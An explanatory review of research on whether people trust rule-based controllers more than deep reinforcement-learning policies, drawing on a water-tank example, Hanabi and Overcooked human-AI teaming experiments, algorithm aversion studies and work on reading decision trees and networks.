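# Human trust in rule-based controllers and in deep reinforcement-learning policies

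## Rules, learned policies and trust

Automatic controllers run much of the equipment in buildings, power grids, water networks and road junctions. A controller repeatedly observes a system's state and chooses an action. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the boiler on or off. Engineers have traditionally built rule-based controllers, writing down explicitly which actions to take under which conditions. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also built controllers by deep reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network through trial and error until it performs well. A common claim is that building managers, grid operators, traffic engineers and regulators trust a short set of rules more than such a network.

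### Two controllers for one tank

A rule-based controller for the pump that fills a small town's water tank might have two rules. It switches the pump on when the water is below 2 m and off when the water is above 4 m. Between those levels, the pump stays on or off as it was. The state, meaning the information the controller acts on, is therefore the water level and whether the pump is running. The possible actions are on and off. The policy is the mapping from states to actions, and an operator can remember all of this one. If the water is at 2.7 m and the pump is running, the operator can tell that it will run until the water passes 4 m. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how easily a person can work out the action from the policy itself.

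For a learned policy nobody writes the mapping. Engineers write a reward instead, a number that the learning algorithm receives after every action. For the tank, the reward goes down by the cost of the electricity the pump has just used, and down by a large penalty if the tank runs dry. The state can also hold more: the hour, the electricity price, recent demand. Iver, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, set out the standard loop. At each time step the controller receives a state and selects an action according to its policy, and then a reward and a new state arrive. The goal is to maximise the discounted return, a sum of present and future rewards:

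R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the controller acts every 15 minutes, γ is 0.99, and the penalty is 1 to 3 points for 15 minutes of pumping, depending on the price, and 1,000 points for a dry tank. A dry tank 24 hours (96 steps) away then counts for 0.99⁹⁶ × 1,000, or about 381 points, which is more than the penalty for a full day of pumping at the top price. A dry tank a week away counts for about 1 point and has almost no effect on today's choice. Whoever picks γ and the dry-tank penalty shapes the policy as surely as the person who picks 2 m and 4 m, but the effects are much harder to see from the numbers.

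A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In one common family of methods, the network takes in the state and estimates the discounted return that will follow each action. The weights start out random, so the estimates are initially useless and the pump switches haphazardly. After each action, the algorithm compares the estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. The estimates improve over many repetitions, and the finished policy picks the action with the higher estimate. Other methods adjust the policy directly or combine the two approaches. For the tank, the learned policy might fill up at night, when electricity is cheap, and let the level sink to 1.5 m on an afternoon when electricity is expensive, whereas the written rules would have started the pump at 2 m.

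Early in training, such a controller repeatedly empties the tank, so the trial and error usually takes place in a simulation, which leaves out some real conditions. Ruddick (2026), in *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems*, a doctoral thesis that compares rules, optimisation and machine learning for home batteries and heat pumps, found that two methods did worse on real hardware than in simulation. Model predictive control, which plans ahead with a mathematical model, did worse because its live input data were not reliable enough. TreeC, the thesis's own method for learning decision trees, did worse because its training data did not represent real conditions well enough. Neither method is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but a network that learns in simulation can have both problems.

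The two tank controllers differ in several ways. People wrote the rules, which fit on two lines, while an algorithm found the learned policy, a network that may hold thousands of weights. The learned policy was also trained to keep the electricity bill low, which the rules don't take into account. An operator who prefers the rules could be reacting to any of these differences, or just to having worked with the rules for twenty years.

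### What trust means

Most of this research uses the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of work on automation in general, including autopilots, navigation aids and process plants, rather than on learned policies. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or machine that acts on someone's behalf) will help achieve an individual's goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The tank operator's goal is to keep water supplied. The operator is uncertain about tonight's demand and vulnerable because they take the calls when the taps run dry.

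Reliance is what the operator does: accepting the controller's actions, checking them, overriding them or switching the controller off. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude in a chain they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, where beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way. An operator may trust the learned policy but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but leave it running because there are forty other tanks to watch. Another widely cited definition treats trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention. The paper *Trust Us* compares the two definitions and connects them through risk, with people forming the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive.

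A system can be easy to understand and still not deserve trust. If the pump is too small for demand in August, the tank will run dry even though anyone can read the two-line controller.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of trust that exceeds a system's capability. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of too little trust, they cite paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Trust also needs to match performance in each situation, not just on average. For example, an operator should be able to trust a learned policy on an ordinary day and take over when a main bursts, if burst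 mains never occurred in the simulation. A review co-authored by Jonker and Tielman notes that researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate trust in AI.

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation has done and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An operator can learn the process from the tank's rules at the start. With the learned policy, the operator can learn the purpose from the reward and gradually sees how it performs, but learns little about the process unless somebody adds an explanation. Research on trust between people suggests that trust with a single basis is volatile. If that also applies to machines, one bad night would reduce trust in the learned policy more than trust in the rules, though this is only a prediction. In experiments on automation that Lee and See report, a small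 fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. People could work around an error once they knew it. This favours controllers that fail predictably, which are not necessarily the ones with readable rules.

### How studies measure trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. A 12-statement scale from 2000, by Jian and colleagues, is still in use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people's use of generative AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for current AI applications in 2025 and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy a system was. Some experiments use a single statement, which saves time, but *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of studies on AI and its explanations, warns that single items are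 usually less reliable and reduce a complex attitude to one agreement or disagreement.

Participants can also compare two agents directly. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues used both methods with 29 people, who played a cooperative card game three times with a rule-based partner and three times with a partner trained by reinforcement learning. After each game, the players rated the statement "I do not trust the agent" from 1 to 7. After all six, they answered "Which agent did you trust more?" on a scale that ran from a strong preference for one partner to a strong preference for the other, with a neutral midpoint. Their final answers clearly favoured the rule-based partner, but the type of partner had no significant effect on the trust ratings after each game. A direct comparison can reveal a preference that separate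 ratings miss, but it doesn't measure how much people trust either partner.

Asking people to predict a system's next action tests their mental model, their working idea of how the system behaves, without mentioning trust. Iver and colleagues showed 40 students and others from the University of Pittsburgh short clips of a learned policy playing Pac-Man, stopped each clip just before a crucial move, and asked which way Pac-Man would go. Half saw ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw maps that shaded each object by its influence on the network's estimates. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, with no significant difference. In one of the ten test clips, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, as a human player might, but it went down for the dots.

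The simplest behavioural measure of trust in a controller that acts by itself is whether the operator takes over. Muir and Moray's 1996 process-control experiments found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators switched to manual control when they distrusted the automation, and monitored it less when they trusted it. Studies of AI that only gives advice measure how often people follow the advice, or how far they move their own estimates towards it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with a stricter standard, which requires people to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Measuring only agreement would give a high score to someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time, even if they never assess the advice.

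### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because studies use the word "trust" for different things. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, contrast two experiments on explanations that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a machine's prediction and reported that explanations raised trust. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire and reported no effect. These results may not conflict, since the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

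However, people who trust automation more do not always use it much more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed correlations between trust in automation and dependence on it and found that the average across people was quite low. In an experiment with language-model advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the system and how often they agreed with it, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Muir and Moray, by contrast, found a high correlation. This may be because each operator's trust and use change together as a machine gets better or worse, even though operators who trust it more than their colleagues do not necessarily use it more. Lee and See cite a model of changes over time that accounted for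 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance, which is consistent with this explanation.

Reliance also depends on factors other than trust. Operators who are confident in their own skill tend to prefer manual control when their trust is low. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists accuracy, task difficulty and earlier experience alongside trust as influences on dependence on automation that is always present. Convenience can also lead people to rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students found human teaching staff more credible than AI but still turned to the AI more, because social barriers made the staff harder to approach.

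Takeovers also stop operators from learning about the controller. An operator can see what a pump controller does only while it is running the pump, and Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust fails to recover fully after a faulty controller improves. A small difference in initial trust can then grow, as one operator leaves the controller on and gains confidence while another switches it off and learns nothing more about it. The absence of takeovers is ambiguous too, since the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not take over before the ship ran aground.

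### Whose trust, and in what

"Stakeholders" covers people who make quite different decisions about the tank.

| Who | What they decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Whether to leave the pump on automatic tonight | What it will do next, and which signs call for a takeover |
| Engineers | Whether to install, adjust or repair the controller | Why it switched when it did, and what a new setting or reward would change |
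| Owners | Whether to pay for it | Savings, maintenance costs and liability |
| Regulators | Whether to permit it | Whether the level stays within safe limits at every moment (an invariant), and who answers for a failure |
| The public | Whether to accept or contest the arrangement | Whether water will come, and whom to hold responsible if it does not |

Most of the people who have to trust a pump controller will never watch the pump. Lee and See point out that trust also comes from reputation, gossip and formal roles. They give the example of engineers, whom people trust without having met them because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, a regulator may trust a two-line controller because of the firm that installed it, without reading it. Experiments seldom cover such cases. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and those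 studies concerned decisions made with AI advice rather than operating industrial plant.

More exactly, the claim is that people with a stake in infrastructure trust a rule-based controller more than a learned policy that does the job about equally well, because they can read the controller, predict it, learn from explanations of it, or answer for it when it fails. In 2004, Lee and See distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, which helps people calibrate their trust. They suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be the better choice, but left the trade-off as a question for research. Ruddick more confidently presents the understandable strategies of TreeC as a great improvement in the trustworthiness of machine learning for energy management. However, tests of cost and comfort, in simulation or on real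 equipment, cannot show that people will trust those strategies more.

Direct evidence would come from an experiment in which working operators run the same tank under both controllers, with similar bills and equally few dry hours, while researchers record ratings, predictions and takeovers together. To isolate a cause, the researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by showing one group the policy as rules and another only the pump's actions, with identical pump behavior. If the difference in trust disappeared once performance and familiarity were equal, readability would not be the explanation. If operators rated the rules higher but took over from both controllers equally often, their preference would be real but have little effect in the control room. If they still trusted the rules more on a tank that ran dry more often under the rules, that would confirm the preference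 and show that it was badly calibrated.

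## Experiments with both kinds of agent

The clearest direct comparison of a rule-based and a learned agent is a 2021 study of the card game Hanabi by Siu and colleagues. Reinforcement learning had already produced superhuman opponents in games such as Go, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could also produce good partners. They expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it, but the results supported neither expectation.

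### The game and the two agents

In Hanabi, players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, each running in order from 1 to 5. The study used the two-player version. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but never their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding earns a token back. The team scores a point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25, and a third wrongly played card ends the game.

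There are too few tokens to describe every card, so experienced players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. For example, many would take a hint about a newly drawn card as an instruction to play it at once, even if they know only its colour. Without a shared convention, the partner learns only the card's colour and may well discard it.

Arthur O'Dwyer published SmartBot, the rule-based agent, in 2019. Its rules include common human conventions. When it played with a copy of itself, it averaged 23.0 points, the most of any rule-based Hanabi agent at the time. Other-Play, the learned agent, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It averaged 24.1 points with a copy of itself.

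Learned agents usually practise with copies of themselves, and two copies can settle on a private code, such as "a red hint means discard your fifth card". Nothing in training discourages the code, because it earns points, but a second pair trained separately will settle on a different one. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI research, reported that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. Other-Play addressed this problem by using the game's symmetry. The five colours are interchangeable, so its training stopped the agent from treating red differently from blue for no reason. Separately trained copies of Other-Play averaged 22.5 points together, which made it the obvious candidate for a partner that could play well with strangers.

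The 29 participants played a practice game and then three games with each agent. They knew that both partners were AI but not which was which, and the researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. The questionnaire after every game had 12 statements about the agent, the team and the participant's own play, and the final questionnaire had eight questions comparing the "first" and "second" agents. Each participant received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer got another $50, which gave participants a modest incentive to score well.

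### Scores and preferences

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). With 29 participants, this result can't prove that the agents were equally good partners, but it gives no sign that Other-Play was worse. Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second as people learned, so it was important to balance the order of the agents.

The preferences were much less even. Participants preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it more and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, better at Hanabi and better at understanding the game. Participants split only on mental workload. Some explained that Other-Play demanded little effort because they had given up on working with it. One player, whose hints Other-Play kept ignoring, complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

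There is less evidence about trust than about general preference. Ratings of comfort and teamwork after each game depended on the agent, but the paper's table of significant effects does not include the statement about trust. The finding that people trusted SmartBot more is therefore based on one comparison per person, made after the last game. That comparison may not measure trust alone. Participants also called SmartBot the better player, although the scores do not support this, so some may have judged the agent they disliked to be worse on every question.

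Still, the people who did best with Other-Play preferred SmartBot. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, and nobody scored 25. When the researchers asked which agent they preferred, all three chose the most extreme answer in favour of SmartBot. Their totals over three games, out of a possible 75, were 57 with Other-Play against 28 with SmartBot, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35. The participant with the highest total across all six games also scored higher with Other-Play, by 68 to 54, and preferred SmartBot. These are only four people, but a preference for higher scores cannot explain their answers.

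### Experienced players and novices

Much of the dislike came from people who knew the game well. The researchers split the participants by self-rated experience into 19 experienced players and 10 novices. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the novices did on five statements: whether the team was playing well, whether the teamwork was good, whether they understood the agent's intentions, whether it understood theirs, and whether they felt comfortable. The difference was more than one standard deviation on all but the first.

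Siu and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Gary Klein's account of expert decisions, in which experts save effort by recognising a situation as a familiar type. Experts lose that advantage when a partner's moves fit none of the types they know. Siu and colleagues also note that experience correlated significantly with score only in the SmartBot games, which would suggest that expertise did not help with Other-Play. This second argument is weak because the two correlations were close (0.25 and 0.19).

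Scores from another experiment support the explanation better. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues recruited 56 people of varying skill, who each played one game with a human expert and one with each of two learned agents. Random usernames and artificial delays hid which partners were machines. The researchers had trained one agent to respond well to a network that imitated human players. The other was their own more elaborate version, described below. The table leaves out two people who had only just learned the rules.

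| Self-described skill | People | With a human expert | With the simpler learned agent | With the elaborate learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Experts scored about 4 to 6 points lower with a learned agent than with a fellow expert, while beginners scored more than 5 points higher with the agent than with a human expert. The standard errors are over 2 points in most cells, so the exact sizes mean little, but the direction makes sense. Experts who follow the same forums share a few well-known sets of conventions, and they do much worse with a partner who doesn't share them. Beginners have no such conventions. They did badly with the human experts, each of whom had played for more than 500 hours, so a skilled partner can be hard to play with even when that partner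 is a person.

This is relevant to infrastructure because the people who judge a new controller are usually the most experienced ones. An operator who has run a tank for twenty years has more expectations that a learned policy could violate than a trainee does. Both experiments tested this only in a card game and relied on players to rate their own skill.

### Rules or conventions?

Siu and colleagues tested one agent of each kind, and the two differed in more than how their policies were produced. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that programmers usually build rule-based Hanabi agents to fit the way people play. SmartBot had human conventions built in. Other-Play had learned its conventions from partners trained by the same method, and its designers assumed that future partners would be trained that way too, whereas people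 agree on conventions before a game and go over their mistakes afterwards. Other-Play's protection against private codes was also incomplete. Some Other-Play agents still used colour hints to tell a partner to discard the fifth card, which a person could work out only after long observation.

The participants also never saw SmartBot's rules, only the moves each agent made on a screen. The study therefore cannot show that people trust a rule-based agent because they can read its rules. At most, it shows that people prefer behaviour they recognise, and it leaves open whether a neural network could produce that behaviour.

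A second comparison has the same difficulty, but more severely. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. The students then used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate each partner on 14 statements about how well it cooperated. The human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. The gap between the two agents was 1.22 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

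However, Rainbow had learned Hanabi by playing with Piers, and an agent that trains with a single partner tends to play poorly with anybody else. Piers's rules, by contrast, came from human play. The researchers expected Rainbow to get the lowest ratings. They were validating a questionnaire and needed partners of clearly different quality, so they had no reason to make the two agents equally good. The Hanabi part of the study also left out their measure of trustworthiness. Its result shows that students can tell a good partner from a bad one, but it adds little about how rule-based and learned agents compare in general.

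### Learned agents that people rated highly

A fairer test needs several agents of each kind, including learned ones without private codes. The 2021 team included these in a larger experiment. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) recruited 241 people, each of whom played four games with one agent and four with another. The pool of eight agents included SmartBot, Other-Play and three versions of a learned agent called Off-Belief. Again, participants did not know which agents they had played with. After each set of games they rated six statements, including "I trust the bot to do the right thing", and the researchers added the scores to get a teamwork rating.

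The Off-Belief agents, which were trained without human games, received some of the highest ratings. Like Other-Play, they are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, but they treat hints differently. The first version learns to act only on what a hint literally reveals, not on why a partner might have given it. The second version learns to play with a partner who behaves like the first, and so on, up to the fourth. Conventions can still develop, but they build on the plain meaning of the hints, so a person may be able to follow them. The researchers concluded that learned partners can be preferable to rule-based ones, a question they had left open in 2021.

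SmartBot and Other-Play also received similar ratings this time. The 2025 paper presents this as consistent with the 2021 study, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong preference that made that study well known. A likely reason for the difference is that few of the 241 people encountered both agents, so most rated one without being able to compare it with the other. Whatever the reason, the 2021 preference now seems less like a general fact about the two agents.

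The larger pool also let the researchers look for the behaviour that people liked or disliked. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, yet the scores predicted the teamwork ratings only weakly. Excluding an agent that played randomly, the correlation was 0.203, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other, unrelated AI agents did not predict the ratings at all. Other-Play scored highest on that measure, well ahead of SmartBot.

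Apparent blunders mattered more. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as "questionable". When the marked move was a played card, 43% of the time the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. Agents that more often discarded a card they could have played also had lower ratings. Each additional percentage point of such discards went with a drop of 9 points on the 35-point teamwork scale. That estimate comes from seven agents that differ in many other ways, and SmartBot made this mistake more often than Other-Play when the agents played each other (about 0.4% of moves against 0.1%). Blunders are a plausible cause of low ratings, but they do not explain the ranking by themselves.

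Siu and colleagues note that people can think only a few moves ahead, and may also mistake a sound long-term plan for an error. For example, an operator used to seeing the pump start at 2 m would see a fault when the learned policy let the water tank's level sink to 1.5 m during an afternoon of expensive electricity. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look like errors, or telling people about those moves in advance. The first option gives up some performance to win acceptance, a trade-off that Lee and See left open in 2004.

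### Training an agent for human partners

Off-Belief works well with people even though it didn't learn from them. Other researchers have tried to include human partners, or substitutes for them, in training. Many used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must prepare soups without getting in each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of a human player.

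Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a remedy called Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers train many agents, each from a different random starting point, by having them play with copies of themselves. They save each agent at several stages, from beginner to fully trained, and then train a new agent to do well with all the saved versions. The new agent can't rely on any one private code because its partners use different ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes this mixture as a simulated population with varied skill. In the kitchen game, people scored higher with the new agent than with agents from three other methods, and strongly preferred it. Since all the agents were learned, the experiment shows that the choice of training partners can greatly change people's preferences, but not how a rule-based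 cook would have fared.

Training with a varied population of partners prepares an agent only for what those partners do. In one kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice, so agents that train for points all cook it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that when a person decides to make tomato soup there, the Fictitious Co-Play agent ruins the plan. It had not trained with partners who would accept fewer points to avoid onions.

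The method has also worked poorly in Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human players from more than 100,000 two-player games on a site for enthusiasts. They trained networks to copy the moves in those games, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play. Each candidate agent played 1,000 games with the stand-ins. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 14.01 points and Other-Play 13.91, while Off-Belief reached 21.04, close to the 22.76 that the stand-ins averaged with each other.

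Other-Play's median score in these games was 19, far above its average. A third mistake reduces the score to zero under the rule used here, so the gap suggests many decent games and a substantial number with very low scores. A person playing with such a partner might reasonably distrust it despite its good typical score. This is an inference from the scores, since no live players took part and the simulated stand-ins could not report what they thought of their partners. The stand-ins also imitate people who follow one published family of conventions, so they might be poor substitutes for the general public. But the agent that did best here is of the same type as the learned agents that Siu and colleagues' participants rated highly.

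The most direct approach is to penalise moves that people would not make. Hu and colleagues did this for the elaborate agent in their experiment. They started with a network that imitates about 240,000 human games and gives the probability π(a) that a person would make move a. During training, their agent then looks for the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log π(a)

where Q(a) is the estimated future score after the move and λ sets how strongly human habits count. They set λ to 0.1. A move that people make half the time then loses about 0.07 points, and one that they make once in a thousand loses about 0.69. The agent will choose the strange move only if it expects to gain at least 0.62 points more from it. During real games, it also looks ahead to avoid severe mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

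Across all 56 people, this agent averaged 17.18 points, the simpler learned agent 16.73 and the human experts 14.54. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the lead over the experts is only suggestive. The researchers did not test a rule-based agent or ask participants about trust, so the study shows only that a learned agent can work with strangers about as well as a skilled person can. Comparing its averages with those of other studies would be unwise, because scores depend heavily on who is playing. For example, the games that Hu and colleagues collected for training averaged 15.88 points, while the two-player games released by Dizdarević and colleagues averaged 23.37.

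Given these results, conventions explain the 2021 preference better than learning or neural networks do. The strongest evidence is Off-Belief, a learned network that people liked. Nobody has held behaviour constant and varied only the kind of policy behind it, for example with a network that imitates SmartBot move for move. Players who could not see how the two agents worked would presumably rate them the same.

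The lesson may apply less strongly to infrastructure. A Hanabi player must infer a partner's intentions on every turn, whereas a pump controller does not depend on hints from its operator. Siu and colleagues warned against generalising beyond the game. Few studies have compared the two kinds of agent in settings closer to a control room, although researchers have tested a rule-based and an optimising agent in air traffic control.

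### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also distrust a learned policy because they dislike being told what to do by a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their algorithms were statistical forecasting models, not controllers or products of reinforcement learning. In five studies, participants watched forecasts being made by a model, a person, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake.

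In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found a way to weaken the effect. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect model. They were considerably more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they did better as a result. Tight limits on the adjustment hardly reduced the benefit, which suggests that people wanted some control rather than a lot of it. A rule-based pump controller already offers this, because an operator can change the 2 m in its rule to 2.2 m. An engineer could give the learned policy a similar setting, such as a minimum level that the operator chooses. Experiments would need to test whether operators would then use it more, since adjusting one forecast is quite different from adjusting a policy that acts all day.

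Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Across several experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The tasks included judging a quantity from a picture and predicting the popularity of songs. The effect was smaller when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also smaller among experienced professional forecasters, who followed the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

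These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had watched an algorithm make errors, while participants in the appreciation experiments were mostly taking advice from an algorithm they had not seen fail. The studies also measured different kinds of reliance: Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to hand over a decision, while the appreciation experiments asked how far they would revise an estimate.

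Neither tendency can explain a preference between two machines. If a player rates every non-human partner two points lower, SmartBot and Other-Play both lose two points and the gap between them does not change. A general dislike of machines would lower the ratings of both agents relative to human partners. The students in Attig and colleagues' experiment learned whether each partner was a person or a machine before they rated it, but the average gap between human partners and Piers was only 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 between Piers and Rainbow. Resistance among experts does not explain the ratings either. Logg and colleagues' professionals discounted an algorithm's advice, but the experienced Hanabi players rated SmartBot as highly as the novices did and objected only to Other-Play.

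A more specific form of aversion could still play a part. If people are quick to give up on a machine after an error, they will give up sooner on the machine with the more conspicuous errors, even if both achieve the same score. That would fit the complaints about Other-Play and the "questionable" moves, and experiments on predictable errors are also relevant. People may also dislike the AI label itself. The Hanabi players did not know which partner ran on rules, but an operator usually knows which controller the vendor sells as AI. Dislike of that label would lower trust in the learned policy but not in the rule-based one, and an experiment that hides the labels cannot detect this effect.

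## Reading a policy

The Hanabi players judged their partners by watching them play and never saw SmartBot's rules, whereas an operator can usually open a rule-based controller and read it. Readability can explain why people trust rules only if rules are easier to read than a neural network and easier reading leads to more trust. Researchers have studied the first condition much more than the second.

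### Tracing one action and reading everything

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) divides simulatability into two senses, following Zachary Lipton's 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. One is the effort of tracing the policy, or working out its action for a given state. The other is the effort of reading the whole policy. Tracing or reading the water tank's two rules takes seconds.

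Reading a whole decision tree can take far more work than tracing one of its actions. A tree starts with one test, such as whether the water is below 2 m, and each answer leads either to another test or to an action, called a leaf. To trace one action, a reader follows a single branch. A tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, but if all its branches are equally long, a reader goes through only ten of them to reach an action.

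A neural network offers no such shortcut. Consider one with 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 4 outputs. It would suit LunarLander, a standard exercise in which a controller lands a simulated spacecraft, because the spacecraft's state consists of eight numbers and its engines accept four commands. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the results and one further adjustable number, called a bias, and typically replaces a negative total with zero. The outputs work the same way but keep their negative totals. The weights and biases together make up the network's parameters:

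(8 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 4 + 4) = 576 + 4,160 + 260 = 4,996

Tracing one action takes up to 4,864 multiplications, one for each weight. At ten seconds each, these would take a person about 13 and a half hours, but the tank's controller acts every 15 minutes. A computer can do the sums instantly, but the operator then learns the action without having read the policy.

| Policy | Reading everything | Tracing one action |
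|---|---|---|
| Tank rules | 2 rules | 1 or 2 comparisons |
| Full tree, three tests deep | 7 tests, 8 leaves | 3 comparisons |
| Balanced tree with 1,024 leaves | 1,023 tests, 1,024 leaves | 10 comparisons |
| Network with two hidden layers of 4 units | 76 parameters | up to 64 multiplications |
| Network with two hidden layers of 64 units | 4,996 parameters | up to 4,864 multiplications |

Both networks in the table have 8 inputs and 4 outputs. The large tree is easier to trace than the small network, but it would fill many pages, while the network would fit on an index card. For this reason, Lipton argued that a compact network can be easier to read in full than a deep tree. However, a reader can see all 76 of the small network's numbers without understanding them. Changing one weight can alter the action in many unrelated states, while changing one test in a tree affects only the states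 that reach it.

How much of a policy someone has to read depends on what they need to know. An operator can find out what a pump will do now by tracing a single action. A regulator who wants to know whether the controller could ever let a tank run dry has to check every branch, because any of them might contain an action that allows it.

### Experiments with readers

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey of 15 people about policies for cart-pole, a task in which a controller moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Each participant received a decision tree, a rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how interpretable and usable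 the policy was, while the researchers timed them.

Participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them, even though the researchers had made the network easier than usual. They had limited its weights to two possible values and left out the step that replaces negative totals with zero. When they showed participants the full network afterwards, people consistently said they would have abandoned the task. The sample was small, at 15 people, and the paper reports ratings and times but not how many actions people got right.

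Reinforcement learning produced both the tree and the rule list, so a learned policy can be readable. In cart-pole, the tree scored almost as well as the full network, averaging 499.5 points against 500. But cart-pole is a very small task, with four numbers in its state and two actions.

A larger experiment varied only the format of a policy. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants predicted what a simulated self-driving car would do on a three-lane highway. Each received the car's policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a program of if-else statements, a paragraph generated from the tree, or a simplified text with plainer wording and indentation. All four described the same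 full tree, three tests deep.

The researchers took this policy from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified for such a car. In effect, participants read a rule-based controller in four formats, not a neural network.

They first watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next actions from five options, without any description of the policy. They then repeated the task with the description in front of them. Each time they also stated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a number c from 0.2 to 1. With δ equal to 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the score was

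score = (sum of c × δ after reading) − (sum of c × δ before reading)

For example, someone who first answered a question wrongly with moderate confidence (−0.6) and then correctly with high confidence (+0.8) gained 1.4 points. Greater confidence therefore raises the score for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.

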